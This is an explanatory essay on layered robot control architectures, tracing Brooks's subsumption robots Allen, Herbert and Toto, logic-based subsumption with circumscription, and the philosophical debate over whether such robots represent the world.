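Fixed priority is still commonly used. In ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, a package called twist_mux accepts velocity commands from several sources, each with a priority and a time limit. A joystick can have higher priority than the navigation program, which then regains control of the wheels when the joystick has sent no commands for longer than its time limit. Nav2, the main navigation system for ROS, uses a behaviour tree to decide when to plan a route, follow it or try to recover from a failure.

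### Layers in the vertebrate brain

Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates*, find a good deal in common between subsumption and the brain, though Brooks never offered subsumption as a model of the brain. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson proposed in 1884 that higher centres of the nervous system suppress lower ones that remain intact, so damage at the top should return control to the next level down. Experiments on animals fit this well. Cats and rats without a cerebral cortex still search for food, shiver when cold and fight or flee when attacked, though clumsily. Without most of the forebrain, they can no longer produce complete behaviours, but they can still stand, walk and groom. With only the hindbrain and spinal cord left, they can't stand unaided, but they can still make most of the component movements.

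Development often follows the same order. Young rats respond to a sight or sound by reflex several days before they can learn a response to it. Prescott and colleagues warn against concluding from this that development repeats evolution, since a brain might have layers because layers are efficient and robust.

The lesions show what the lower levels can do alone, but they are weaker evidence about how an intact brain settles conflicts between levels. Prescott and colleagues think subsumption is an incomplete account of this process. They argue that vertebrates also have specialised machinery for selection in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that influence systems at many levels. This machinery would act as a central switch alongside the layers, and they suggest that robots could use one too. Such a switch would be closer to DAMN's arbiter than to Allen, where no single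 component compares all the commands.

### Choosing an action without settling the facts

None of these ways of combining commands requires determining which layer is right about the world. Suppose there is no cabinet in the first example, and the obstacle layer vetoes left because of a false sonar echo. Straight ahead still wins the vote, because the arbiter receives scores for headings and never checks whether the left is blocked. Ranking or averaging the commands wouldn't involve that check either. The goal layer can keep treating the left as open while the obstacle layer treats it as closed, and the robot can keep operating without either layer being corrected.

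Arkin's schemas do contain something like doubt. When the robot sees a patch that might be an obstacle, a perceptual schema tracks it and estimates the certainty that it is one. If the patch turns out to be a shadow, the robot discards it before it affects the wheels. In Arkin's simulations, lower certainty also meant a smaller S. If doubt about the post reduces S from 2.5 to 1.75 metres, the repulsion at 1.5 metres falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Arkin calls such an estimate a "measure of belief". But the estimate stays within one schema, and the program that adds the vectors receives only the resulting force, so it can't distinguish an uncertain obstacle nearby from a certain one further away.

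Robots can also settle questions of fact without one layer overriding another. In the second event of the 1993 contest, Alfred had an accurate map of a maze but didn't know where in the maze it was. It followed a wall and recorded its turns until the sequence matched only one place on the map. The deliberator found the match by searching the map, and no other layer had a rival answer to override.

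## How layers act on inconsistent assumptions

Allen has no program like Alfred's deliberator that could settle a question of fact for the whole robot. Its layers work properly under different conditions. Those conditions can't always hold in the room at the same time, and no module checks whether they do.

### The assumption of a layer

An assumption of a layer is a condition that must hold in the world for the layer's response to serve its purpose. A turnstile has an assumption in the same sense. Its purpose is to let paying people through, but it unlocks for any metal disc with the size and weight of a coin. It therefore assumes that the disc is money, although neither of its two states stands for money. A designer may store an assumption as a sentence, as in Shakey's model, but doesn't have to.

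One way to find a layer's assumptions is to imagine changing the room, but not the wiring, until the layer's response becomes useless. In the lowest layer, runaway drives Allen away from whatever returns strong echoes. This keeps the robot from touching a person standing there, but it is useless if the echoes are false, so one of the layer's assumptions is that something solid stands where the sonar readings put it. The exploring layer's headings would be useless if no route led to the goal, so one of its assumptions is that the robot can get there by steering around whatever is in the way.

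A layer's assumptions also depend on its purpose, which isn't always clear. Squirt, a 50-gram robot that Brooks described in 1990, moves in a spiral until it finds a dark place and stops there. If its two microphones then pick up a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, a second layer drives it towards the source of the noise, where it looks for a new place to hide. This layer may be meant to keep Squirt near people, in which case it assumes that people made the noise, or it may be meant to move Squirt only when nobody is about, in which case it assumes that silence means people have left. The program is the same either way, so inspecting it would not show which purpose the layer has.

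### Conflicting commands, readings and assumptions

Layers can be at odds in three ways, which are easy to run together because they often occur at the same time:

- Commands conflict when the motors can't carry them out together.
- Sensor readings conflict when they give values for the same quantity that can't both be right.
- Assumptions conflict when the world can't satisfy all of them at once.

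A robot's commands can conflict even when its assumptions about the world are consistent. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* mentions a robot that is inspecting the ties of a railway track when it hears a train. It has to stay on the track to inspect the last ten ties, but it has to leave to be safe. The facts that a train is coming and that ten ties remain are consistent. Better sensors wouldn't remove the conflict, because a robot with fully accurate information would still have to choose between staying and leaving.

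Sensor readings can conflict without causing problems for the layers. Brooks cites work by Anita Flynn, who combined sonar, which measures depth reasonably well but covers a wide angle, with infrared sensing, which is very accurate about direction but terrible at measuring depth. Suppose the sonar measures a chair's distance as 1 metre and the infrared sensor measures it as 1.6 metres. A designer can have the robot use the sonar for distance and the infrared sensor for direction. The two distances still differ, but no response depends on the infrared one, and the robot sends its motors a single command.

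Layers can act on inconsistent assumptions even when their commands agree and no sensor readings conflict. In a hypothetical patrol robot, one layer drives through open doorways to get from room to room, and another parks in front of closed doors to guard them. The robot's only camera detects door frames but can't tell whether a door is open. When a frame appears at the end of the corridor, both layers send the command to drive straight ahead. The first acts on the assumption that the door is open and the second on the assumption that it is closed, which can't both be true.

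Subsumption settles conflicts between commands through suppression and inhibition. For conflicting sensor readings, Brooks argued in 1986 that most never need to be brought together. He suggested that perhaps only the extremely reliable ones should enter a central representation, if there is one, while each layer processes the sensor values it needs in its own way. He cited pigeons, which have more than four independent systems for finding their direction. They don't seem to combine these systems, and one tends to dominate depending on the conditions.

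The group later made a similar arrangement work with two poor vision routines. One tracked a moving blob in the image but often lost it. The other detected motion, but its output was noisy, especially when the robot was moving. The program switched between them whenever one failed, and could reliably follow moving objects, including a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. But in 1990 Brooks still considered it an open problem how to handle several sources of perceptual information when a robot does need to combine them.

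For conflicting assumptions, the architecture has no mechanism at all.

### Allen at the wall

Allen's stalemate at the wall began with its sonar-based search for a corridor, where a reading that was too long could place the goal on the far side of the wall. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* doesn't say what caused these errors in the physical robot. One possible cause appears in the paper's simulator, where beams glance off several walls before they return. Sonar measures distance by time of flight, so the longer path produces a reading that is too long.

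Pathplan sent headings towards this goal just as it would have if the way had been open, because a corridor's angle and distance don't indicate whether a wall is in the way. As Allen came closer, the repulsion produced by the wall's echoes opposed the heading more and more strongly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the heading pulls with a force of 5, and the wall acts like a single obstacle straight ahead that pushes with a force of 1 at 1 metre. Avoid sends no command if the resulting movement would take less than a second, which in this example means the remaining force is below 1.

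| Distance to the wall | Push from the wall | Remaining force | Avoid's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 1.0 | 4.0 forwards | drive forwards |
| 0.60 m | 2.8 | 2.2 forwards | drive forwards |
| 0.45 m | 4.9 | 0.1 forwards | nothing |
| 0.40 m | 6.3 | 1.3 backwards | back away |

The forces cancel at about 45 centimetres, but the threshold widens this point into a band from about 41 to 50 centimetres. If the robot comes to rest anywhere in the band, it stays there.

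A chair leg would rarely trap Allen in this way, because if the robot is slightly to one side of the leg, part of the push is sideways and moves the robot around it. A long flat wall pushes the robot straight back wherever it stands. If the goal lies diagonally behind the wall, the pull toward the goal moves the robot along the wall until the goal is directly opposite and no sideways force remains.

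Brooks writes that the robot then sits still, "defeated by the obstacle". He doesn't explain why Runaway fails to move the robot back once Avoid has stopped sending commands, but Avoid's last command may still have been blocking Runaway's. After a few idle seconds, Whenlook resets Pathplan and starts a new scan.

All three kinds of conflict occur here. The scan that produced the goal indicated free space where later echoes indicate a wall. The heading pulls the robot forwards while the obstacle forces push it back. The exploring layer's response is useful only if there is a way through, while the obstacle forces are useful only if something solid is in the way.

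Whenlook ends the stalemate without resolving the inconsistency. It triggers when Allen is idle, whether Allen has reached its goal or been stopped by a wall. Allen therefore drops an unreachable goal by the same steps as one it has reached, and it keeps no record of the wall. The new scan may produce a better goal because Allen is now in a different place, but if the same sonar error happens again, Allen could choose another point behind the same wall.

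### Herbert and the offered can

Allen's layers exchanged messages, but the modules that produced behaviour in the robot Herbert sent each other none. Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert to wander around offices, follow walls, and take empty soda cans from people's desks. Each module received input from sensors and sent its output to an arbitration network, which drove the motors.

The hardware would have made a shared model of the room awkward in any case. Herbert had 24 slow processors, and the links between them carried at most ten packets of 24 bits per second. A laser system with a range of about 12 feet produced a depth image of 256 by 32 pixels every second. At 240 bits per second, sending one such image over one of these links would take more than half a minute, even with a single bit for each pixel. (Four of the processors got at the image through a special memory instead.)

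Brooks describes how the robot picked up a can without any internal message that there was one:

1. The laser-based can finder drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can.
2. The arm's behaviours monitored the shaft encoders on the wheels. When the wheels stopped turning, they started to move the arm.
3. Sensors on the arm located the can, and the arm moved the hand until its two fingers were on either side of it.
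4. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close.
5. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm retracted.

The can finder affected the arm only through the wheels, and the arm affected the hand only by putting it in the right place. Each step started only when its own condition was met, whatever had caused that condition, though an observer would easily imagine a plan that runs through all five steps.

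A person could hand the robot Herbert a can. When she held it between Herbert's fingers, the can broke the beam, the hand closed and the arm retracted, even though Herbert had not found the can on a desk. A robot with a stored plan might have recorded sentences stating that its hand was empty and that the next can was on the desk in front of it. Its programmers would have needed to write a procedure for correcting those sentences when a can arrived early. Herbert stored no expectation about where its next can would come from, so it had nothing to correct when someone handed it one.

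The same arrangement can make the robot respond wrongly when a condition holds for the wrong reason. The arm's response is useful only if the wheels have stopped because there is a can in front of the robot, but the encoders give the same reading if they have stopped because somebody is standing in the way. Similarly, anything that breaks the beam, including a pencil, can trigger the hand's reflex. Brooks emphasises the advantages, such as grasping cans on cluttered desks, and gives no success rate. Herbert was very unreliable, and by the late 1990s there was still no record of it completing a can-collecting trip without a fault.

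### Why a contradiction does no general damage

Stored sentences can make a contradiction far more harmful than a wasted arm movement. In classical logic, any statement whatever follows from a statement p and its negation, not-p. Let p be "door D1 is open", and suppose that both p and not-p have got into Shakey's model:

1. Door D1 is open. (This is p.)
2. Door D1 is not open. (This is not-p.)
3. Door D1 is open, or the box is in room R1. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if one of its parts is true.)
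4. The box is in room R1. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first part of line 3.)

The proof uses no information about the box, so it would work wherever the box was. If Shakey's goal is to have the box in R1, line 4 would mean that STRIPS has nothing to plan. A sensor error about a door could therefore, in principle, leave the robot idle with the box still in the next room. In practice, a theorem prover has limited time and a particular search method, so it may never find this proof, but the logic allows it.

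Allen's layers can't reproduce the derivation, which needs a single reasoner that holds both p and not-p and can infer "p or q" from p for any statement q. The exploring layer's assumption that there is a way through and the lowest layer's assumption that something solid is ahead are not stored as sentences anywhere in the robot. Avoid, where the effects of the two layers meet, only adds forces. A pull of 5 and an opposing push of 5 sum to zero, which can't be a command to turn left at full speed, whereas a theorem prover could derive that command from a contradiction as easily as any other.

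The damage therefore stays local. At the wall, a false assumption in one layer made Allen stand still for a few seconds, but the halt reflex kept working. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* compares the control system to a group of agents, each busy with its "own solipsist world".

This isolation has a drawback, because a contradiction can also be a useful warning. *Commonsense and Embodied Agents* (Shapiro, Amir and colleagues, 2001) compares several robots that reason with stored sentences. In it, David Randell suggests that such a robot could carry on while incoming sensor information is consistent with its goal and plan, and otherwise turn its attention to the new information and make another plan. This requires the plan and the information to be in a form that one program can compare. Such a robot could discover that its goal is behind a wall as soon as the wall comes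 into range, while Allen has to stop before it can discover this.

### Deadlock, oscillation and repeated error

When no part of the robot detects conflicting assumptions, they show up only as bad behaviour. The most obvious case is deadlock, as in Allen's stalemate. Allen escapes only because Brooks gave it a module that reacts to idleness. The module is robust because it works for any cause of idleness, but it takes a few seconds each time and removes none of the causes.

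A robot oscillates when each response creates the conditions for the opposite one. The closest behavior in the 1986 trials was Allen's tendency to overshoot into places where Runaway reacted, which Brooks attributed to the uncalibrated sonars and the obstacle forces. True oscillation was unlikely because the upper layer would have had to send the robot straight back each time, and Wander chose headings at random. A fixed goal makes oscillation likely, as when Arkin's robot HARV rocked back and forth in front of a closed door.

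Brooks remarks that it would be interesting to use the overshoot to adapt some of the robot's parameters. For example, if Runaway kept reacting just after Avoid had finished a movement, that would be evidence that Avoid lets the robot come too close to things, and a learning module could strengthen the obstacle forces until the reactions stopped. This would correct a mismatch between the two layers without either layer storing a sentence. Brooks reports no test of the idea.

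Repeated errors are harder to prevent, because the robot has to keep information from one attempt to the next. After a failure at the wall, a useful record would include at least the position of the bad goal and the fact that the robot never reached it. Allen's Pathplan loses its goal when Whenlook resets it, and Integrate restarts its total from the new position. A designer could add a module that stores failed goals, but it would need a position estimate that the resets don't erase, and errors from slipping wheels would build up in that estimate. Brooks considered absolute coordinates a source of large cumulative errors for this reason and preferred maps of how places relate to one another.

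### A subsumption architecture made of theories

Brooks doubted that logic offered a good way to handle inconsistent assumptions. He wrote in 1990 that symbol systems in their purest forms assume a knowable objective truth, and that handling beliefs that come from partial views of a chaotic world requires much more complex logics. He mentioned nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can remove an earlier conclusion, and thought that such additions made the systems less and less biologically plausible.

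In *Logic-Based Subsumption Architecture*, Amir and Maynard-Reid (1999) rebuilt Brooks's design using a nonmonotonic logic. Each layer is a theory in first-order logic, the kind of logic used for Shakey's sentences about boxes, doors and rooms. Each layer's own theorem prover derives its outputs from its inputs. A lower layer makes default assumptions and withdraws them when a higher layer's conclusions rule them out.

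In the panel discussion with Shapiro and colleagues, Eyal Amir explains how a layer produces an action. The lowest layer's prover tries to show that move(X, Y) holds for some X and Y. If it succeeds, the proof supplies the values, and the resulting formula, for example move(217, 400), becomes the command. Amir admits that the meaning of this formula is unclear. It could mean that the robot is going to move there or that it should, and logicians usually read a formula as a description of the world, not as a command.

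The sentences in a layer come from several sources. Some are there from the start, such as the general statement that moving to a place results in being at that place. Sensors add others, such as the robot's current position. Higher layers send sentences like "there is an object to your left at distance 5 meters". The layer can keep some information over time, such as the previous room, and it derives further sentences by applying its defaults. The general statements and the defaults stay fixed, while the other sentences are updated every cycle.

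The most important default for avoiding obstacles is that the only objects in the world are those the layer can prove exist. Sonars detect some objects, but no sensor indicates that the room contains nothing else. Without this default, the robot could never conclude that a direction is free.

### Circumscription

Circumscription, which the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced, makes this default precise. Given a property, such as containing an object, it limits reasoning to the situations in which as few things have that property as the known sentences allow.

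In a simplified version of the robot's default, there are only three directions: ahead, left and right. Let P(x) mean that there is an object in direction x. The sonars supply one sentence, P(ahead). It rules out every situation in which the way ahead is free but leaves the other two directions open, so four situations are possible. Then a higher layer, which might have a map, sends the sentence P(left):

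| Directions with an object | With the sonar sentence alone | After the higher layer's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | possible, and the smallest set | impossible |
| Ahead and left | possible | possible, and the smallest set |
| Ahead and right | possible | impossible |
| Ahead, left and right | possible | possible |

At first the smallest set contains only "ahead", so the layer concludes that both sides are free and it may turn left. After the message, the smallest set contains "ahead" and "left", so only the right is free and the layer has to turn right.

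In ordinary logic, adding a sentence to a set never removes a conclusion such as "the left is free." The layer here lost that conclusion, which rested on the smallest set, because the new sentence changed which set was smallest. The layer had no stored sentence about the left to delete.

The general definition says the same thing in symbols. If T(P) is everything the layer's theory says about P, the circumscription of P in the theory is

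T(P) ∧ ¬∃p [T(p) ∧ p < P]

Here p < P means that everything with property p also has property P, but not the other way round. The formula holds when P satisfies the theory and no narrower property p does. If the theory contains only the sonar sentence, T(P) is P(ahead). A property that covered both "ahead" and "left" would then fail, because the narrower property that covers only "ahead" also satisfies the theory.

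In the same situation, a higher layer using Brooks's suppression would replace the lower layer's command to turn left with one of its own, so it would need a map and would have to compute a safe command. With circumscription, it sends only the fact about the left, and the lower layer works out the new command. This avoids some of the duplication that critics of subsumption complained about, because the higher layer no longer needs to know how to steer. However, the lower layer has to finish a proof before it can act. Amir notes that designers must decide what a missing answer means, for example that the robot should stay put, continue as before, or stop relying on the last message.

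### The experiments on the Nomad 200

Amir's robot, LiSA, was a Nomad 200, a commercial mobile robot. It used five layers to avoid obstacles and find its way around an office. The layers ran in parallel, sent sentences to one another over a network connection, and all used the same kind of theorem prover, PTTP. In a simulated building, LiSA also used the elevators to travel between offices. Amir and Maynard-Reid report several experiments and conclude that theorem provers for full first-order logic are a feasible way to control a robot. They also claim that the system can pursue several goals at once, react to events and accept changes to its knowledge while running.

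Feasibility was in doubt because older robots that reasoned with logic had taken minutes to make a decision. But the result doesn't show that theorem proving is a better way to avoid obstacles than adding forces. Other members of the panel thought theorem proving belonged in higher layers. Henrik Grosskreutz argued that cameras and laser range-finders usually deliver too much data for a reasoning program, so specialised programs without logic should process it first. On Shapiro's own robot, Cassie, obstacle avoidance ran entirely below its reasoning level.

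LiSA can accept new sentences. According to Amir in the discussion with Shapiro and colleagues, telling the robot that there is always an object very close behind it makes it more "brave", and it moves faster in whatever direction it is going. The sentence may well be false, but it needn't contradict anything in the layer if the robot treats the space behind it as free only by default. The false sentence removes that default, and the robot moves as if the nonexistent object were pushing it forwards.

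### Which conflicts this repairs

Withdrawing defaults repairs one kind of conflict between assumptions, in which a lower layer has assumed something only for lack of information and a higher layer has better information. The object on the left is a typical case. The lower layer's conclusion and the higher layer's fact can't both be true, so the system drops the conclusion, which has less support.

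At Allen's wall, the higher layer was wrong. Suppose the exploring layer of a robot built like LiSA made the same mistake, concluding that a corridor continued for ten metres while the lowest layer had a sonar sentence about a wall half a metre ahead. The lowest layer would have no mistaken default to withdraw. Amir lists higher layers, but not lower ones, among the sources of a layer's beliefs, so the exploring layer could correct its conclusion only if it received the sonar information itself and had a rule for using it.

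Circumscription also can't help when two firm sentences contradict each other inside one layer. If the sonars supply P(ahead) and a higher layer sends not-P(ahead), no situation satisfies both, so there is no smallest set to pick. The four-line derivation then applies to that layer, which could in principle prove move(X, Y) for any values of X and Y. Separate provers keep the contradiction from spreading on its own, but the layer can still send false conclusions to others. A designer could reduce this risk by letting higher layers report only where objects are, and having each layer infer by default where there are none.

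Something similar could happen with LiSA's initial sentence that moving to a place results in being there. If a wheel slips, the position sensors may supply a sentence that contradicts it. Shapiro's rule for Cassie avoids this because Cassie doesn't believe that its action has had an effect until it perceives the effect.

Bad sensor readings are still a problem. A false echo enters a layer as a sentence like any other, and withdrawing defaults makes the error worse, because the phantom obstacle cancels the assumption that the space is free. Amir addresses this with extra reasoning about the sensors, such as comparing a sonar reading with its neighbours or with the previous state. Commands can also still conflict. LiSA still calculates its movements from a field of forces, and Amir mentions that flawed information can lead it to a place where the forces balance, which is how Allen got stuck.

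Layers that never exchange the relevant sentences can also keep inconsistent assumptions indefinitely. Amir says that each layer in a subsumption architecture has a very limited view of the world, and that these views may be inconsistent. He asks, "Should we worry about that?" and leaves the question open. For the patrol robot in the corridor, the inconsistency probably doesn't matter until the robot reaches the door.

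In the same discussion, Mikhail Soutchanski describes a delivery robot that copes better when a higher layer is mistaken. While the robot carries out a plan, a monitoring program compares the observed result of each action with the result that the robot's logical model predicts. When an obstacle that isn't in the model delays the robot between two offices, the monitor computes a new schedule for the remaining deliveries. The monitor can detect the problem because the plan includes an expected result for each action, the kind of expectation that Connell left out of Herbert.

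## Whether layered robots represent the world

Herbert picked up cans without storing any expectation about where they would be, which makes it tempting to conclude that layered robots represent nothing. The title of Brooks's best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, encourages this. But "no representation" can mean at least four different things:

- No symbols: the robot has no internal tokens that it can store, combine and use in inference.
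- No central model: the robot has no single description of the world that its different parts all consult.
- No explicit goals: nothing in the robot spells out what it is supposed to achieve.
- No representation at all: nothing inside the robot stands for anything outside it.

A robot could lack symbols, a central model and explicit goals, and still contain a number that stands for the distance to a wall.

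### What Brooks claimed

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks describes his robots' architecture as having "no manipulable representations, no symbols". It keeps no central model of the world and spreads its data over many small elements. He also rejects explicit representations of goals within the machine.

Allen does not fit this last claim well. The same paper describes its third layer as selecting a goal and then heading for it, and the Pathplan module stores that goal as an angle and a distance. These numbers are less explicit than Shakey's goal formula, because only Pathplan's use of them makes them a goal, but an engineer could still read them to find out where Allen was going.

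Brooks wavered on whether his robots had any representations at all. Müller (2007) collects the relevant passages in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* In *Intelligence without Representation*, finished in 1987 but published in 1991, Brooks writes that the most one can say is that a number passes from one process to another. He denies that such numbers are even implicit representations, because his robots have no variables to fill in, rules to select or choices to make. Elsewhere in the paper, he claims only that a robot needs no "explicit" representation of the world or of its intentions.

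In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks called it invalid to criticise him for advocating no representation at all. He pointed out that his earlier paper had let each layer extract the aspects of the world relevant to it, and added that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world".

Messages in these robots are usually 8 or 16 bits long, and sometimes a single bit. Brooks argues that their meaning depends on what the designer built into both the sender and the receiver, so nobody can interpret a number on a wire without knowing the state of the modules at each end. In the robot Allen, for instance, the Feelforce module sends the same force to Runaway, which uses it as a direction in which to flee, and to Avoid, which uses it as one term in a sum.

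This is a good argument against calling the number a symbol, because the number would lose its meaning if moved to another part of the robot. But it is a poor argument against calling the number a representation, because the formula INROOM(BOX1, R2) would also mean nothing in Shakey without the programs that wrote it and the theorem prover that used it.

### Testing Allen's sonar map and position estimate

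Two of Allen's internal states could plausibly count as representations. The Sonar module sends out a map of obstacles, and the Integrate module keeps a running total of the robot's movements. Four tests help to decide whether these states qualify.

A representation should at least stand in for something, meaning that the rest of the system responds to it in place of the thing itself. The map and Integrate's total both do this. Collide and Feelforce receive only the map, not the echoes, so an engineer who fed them a map with an obstacle on the left could make Allen move right in an empty room. Pathplan gets the robot's position only from Integrate's total. But this test is easy to pass, since the turnstile's unlocked state stands in for a payment in much the same way.

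A representation can also be wrong. Müller uses this to separate representation from information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and information in this sense is never false. He borrows the example of the "Weather Rock", which hangs outdoors beside a sign explaining that if the rock is wet, it is raining. The rock carries information about the weather, as any outdoor rock does. A thermometer, unlike an ordinary rock, has the function of representing the temperature, and it can fail at that.

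Suppose a wall stands 1 metre from Allen, but the sensor picks up a stray echo that has travelled 6 metres and gives a reading of 3 metres. The reading is wrong if it represents the distance to the wall, but right if it represents half the distance the sound travelled. On the second interpretation, it would be right after almost any false echo. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such interpretations the disjunction problem.

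If the reading is wrong because Brooks built the module to find obstacles, then the error depends on his purpose. Müller raises the same worry about the metal strip in a thermostat, which seems to lose its function of measuring temperature if people start using the thermostat for something else. When a wheel slips, Integrate's total is wrong as a measure of how far the robot has moved but correct as a measure of how far the wheels have turned, so whether it is in error also depends on what it is meant to measure.

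A harder test is whether the robot can use an internal state when the thing it stands for is absent. The review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who expected to find inner models wherever tasks become "representation-hungry" by concerning things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. The sonar map does badly on this test because new readings replace it about every second, so Allen stops avoiding a person almost as soon as she is out of range. The position estimate does better. No sensor reading marks the spot that Allen is heading for, so Pathplan can direct it there only by comparing the stored goal with the estimate.

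The philosopher William Ramsey has asked whether a supposed representation functions as it does because of what it stands for. The float in a toilet cistern rises with the water and closes the valve. Its height corresponds to the water level, but a plumber can explain the mechanism without saying that the float stands for anything. To explain how a map helped a hiker reach a hut, however, we have to mention that the lines on the map match the paths.

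The sonar map is somewhere in between. Feelforce turns the sonar readings into a force, much as the float moves the valve, and no module stores the readings for later. But the force points the right way only if the arrangement of the readings matches that of the obstacles.

The position estimate is more like the hiker's map. Suppose the goal is 4 metres straight ahead, and a chair has made Allen swerve, so that Integrate's total is 2 metres forward and 1 metre to the right. Subtracting the total from the goal leaves 2 metres forward and 1 metre to the left, so the new heading is about 27 degrees to the left of the original one and the remaining distance is about 2.2 metres. This works because the numbers are related to each other in the same way as the places are, so if Allen represents anything, it represents how far it has moved and in what direction.

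### Toto's landmark map

Allen loses its position estimate at the next search, but Toto, a later robot from the same group, keeps a map. Maja Matarić programmed Toto, which had twelve sonars and a compass. Her report *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990) describes three layers. The lowest uses reflex-like rules to make the robot trace the edges of walls and furniture. The next detects landmarks from the robot's motion, and the third learns the map.

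The map begins as identical groups of finite state machines. When the middle layer detects with enough confidence that the robot is passing a wall, a corridor or a cluttered area, one unused group becomes the node for that landmark. Links then form between this node and those of neighbouring landmarks. The map's modules are of the same sort as those in the rest of the control system, and they also plan routes.

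They do it by spreading activation, which means that a signal starts at the goal and travels along the links. Suppose Toto is at corridor A and somebody presses the button for wall D. The distances here are made up:

1. Node D sends a signal to its two neighbours, B and C, which are 5 and 9 metres away from it.
2. B is 4 metres from A, so the signal that reaches A through B has a total of 9 metres. C is 3 metres from A, so the signal through C has a total of 12.
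3. A is the node for the robot's current place. It receives both signals, and the robot sets off towards B because that total is smaller.
4. When Toto arrives, B becomes the current node, and the signal from D now gives the direction for the last 5 metres.

No module ever holds the whole route. If somebody requests two destinations at once, the robot goes to the nearer one first.

Toto's map passes all four tests more convincingly than anything in Allen. Its nodes stand in for places, including places far out of sensor range. Toto's routes are useful only because the map's links match the way those places are connected.

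The map can also be wrong in a way that affects the robot. The nodes predict which landmark should come next and compare the prediction with the landmark detector's output. Brooks writes that Matarić's first version planned routes without such expectations. Adding them let the robot find its place on the map again after getting lost, and a rough position estimate from the compass later made similar places easier to tell apart. Unlike Allen, Toto also kept track of failures. If it couldn't reach a goal, it updated the map and looked for another route. According to *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, Toto went through more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, with a marker on its base to draw its path on the floor tiles.

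Brooks writes that the robot Toto shows layered systems can have expectations, plans and goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. He therefore cannot be read as opposing all representation. Toto also weakens his earlier rejection of explicit goals, since pressing a button on the robot selects one place as the goal.

It is less clear whether Toto lacks a central model. Its map is spread over many modules, so it isn't central in where it is stored. But any other layer that sends the robot to a known landmark has to use the map, and that shared use is much of what people mean by a central model.

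Toto lacks symbols. Unlike Shakey's tokens, node B works only in its own position in the map. To make Toto stay out of corridor A until the floor dries, a designer would probably have to add a new kind of signal to the nodes. A robot with stored sentences and suitable rules would need only one more sentence.

### Vera and Simon's broad notion of a symbol

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argue that Brooks's robots do have symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern that designates something and that a system can compare with other patterns. It doesn't have to resemble a word. A symbol may designate a sensory stimulus, a motor action or another symbol, and a system may go straight from a sensory symbol to a motor symbol without planning.

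Allen fits this description because it converts sonar readings into motor commands step by step. Vera and Simon therefore call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

They also argue that quick reactions to a changing world are no evidence against symbols. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One of their programs, which consists of rules that operate on symbols, solves it by looking at where the disks are. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the goal peg and moves it there if it can. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move the largest such disk to the remaining peg, and so on. The program keeps no plan or list of unfinished goals, so it can carry on even if an experimenter rearranges the disks halfway through.

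The best reply is that this notion of a symbol is too broad. If a number that triggers a motor is a symbol, then Allen is a symbol system, and a thermostat nearly is too. Brooks was rejecting tokens that a system can recombine and reason with, and Vera and Simon don't show that Allen has any. They do show that a program can be both reactive and symbolic, so Allen's behaviour alone can't establish that it lacks symbols. To find out whether it has symbols like Shakey's, one has to examine its wiring.

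### Müller's view that the difference is central control

Like Vera and Simon, Müller finds no important difference between Allen and Shakey in this respect, but he concludes that neither kind of robot has representations of its own. A "20" in a computer's memory looks like a representation to people because they read numbers, and the setting of a logic gate doesn't, but this makes no difference to the machine. On his view, a formula in a traditional program represents a room for the programmers, as an "F" on a school report represents failure for the student. The program would have representations of its own only if its states had the function of representing independently of what anybody uses them for, and Müller leaves open whether any function is like that.

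According to Müller, Brooks's robots are still distinctive in having no central control, meaning that no part of a robot collects the information and decides what to do.

Müller is right that a formula doesn't represent a room just because it contains the word "room". However, Shakey's formulas differ from Allen's messages in more than appearance, because STRIPS can combine the formulas to derive new ones and would still do so if nobody could read them. This difference in how the robots work concerns symbols rather than control.

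A robot can also have central control or a central model without the other. The arbiter in Rosenblatt's DAMN chooses every command, but it has no description of the world. A designer could instead build a robot in which several independent layers use one shared map without a central controller.

Toto is the hardest case for Müller. One can say that Matarić gave the robot's nodes their general function of keeping track of places, but the programmers didn't decide which node would stand for which corridor. That depended on where the robot had been and the order in which it met the landmarks, so a researcher would need to know the robot's history to read its map.

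### Kirsh and the need for concepts

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) thinks that the argument over representation obscures a more important one about how much a creature can do without concepts. He notes that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose messages vary with things in the environment. If that were enough for representation, Brooks would already accept that his robots have representations. Kirsh takes Brooks to believe that a creature can do almost everything without concepts.

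Having a concept, in Kirsh's sense, means being able to apply the same property to different things. Someone who has the concept of red can grasp that both apples and paint can be red, and can consider whether something would be red under other circumstances. Someone who can think about a particular person can also make other judgements about her and recognise her when they meet again. Kirsh doesn't insist that concepts require sentence-like tokens in the head. He also allows for states that carry explicit information without being concepts, such as the edges that a vision system finds on the way to recognising an object, which are useful only at that stage of processing. Allen's sonar map looks like a state of this kind.

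Kirsh presents Brooks's side fairly. A person can do a jigsaw puzzle largely by looking for the next piece that fits, so the task demands much more of vision than of reasoning. An insect that feeds, wanders and flees can look as if it is choosing between goals, even though its wiring only switches each activity on or off in response to the current situation. Kirsh sums up the approach as replacing representation with control.

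He doubts that the exchange works everywhere. His examples of where it may fail include taking advice, recalling similar cases, leaving oneself a reminder and imagining what would happen, all of which people do constantly. He argues that using concepts needn't be slow, because a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds. He also argues that concepts are either necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control or make them computationally simpler.

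The robot Toto, which came after Kirsh revised his paper in January 1988, is probably the best answer Brooks's side has to Kirsh. Toto can recognise a landmark it has encountered before, which is one of the abilities Kirsh connects with concepts, and it can find a route to a place that is out of sight. This makes it risky to claim that any given task requires concepts.

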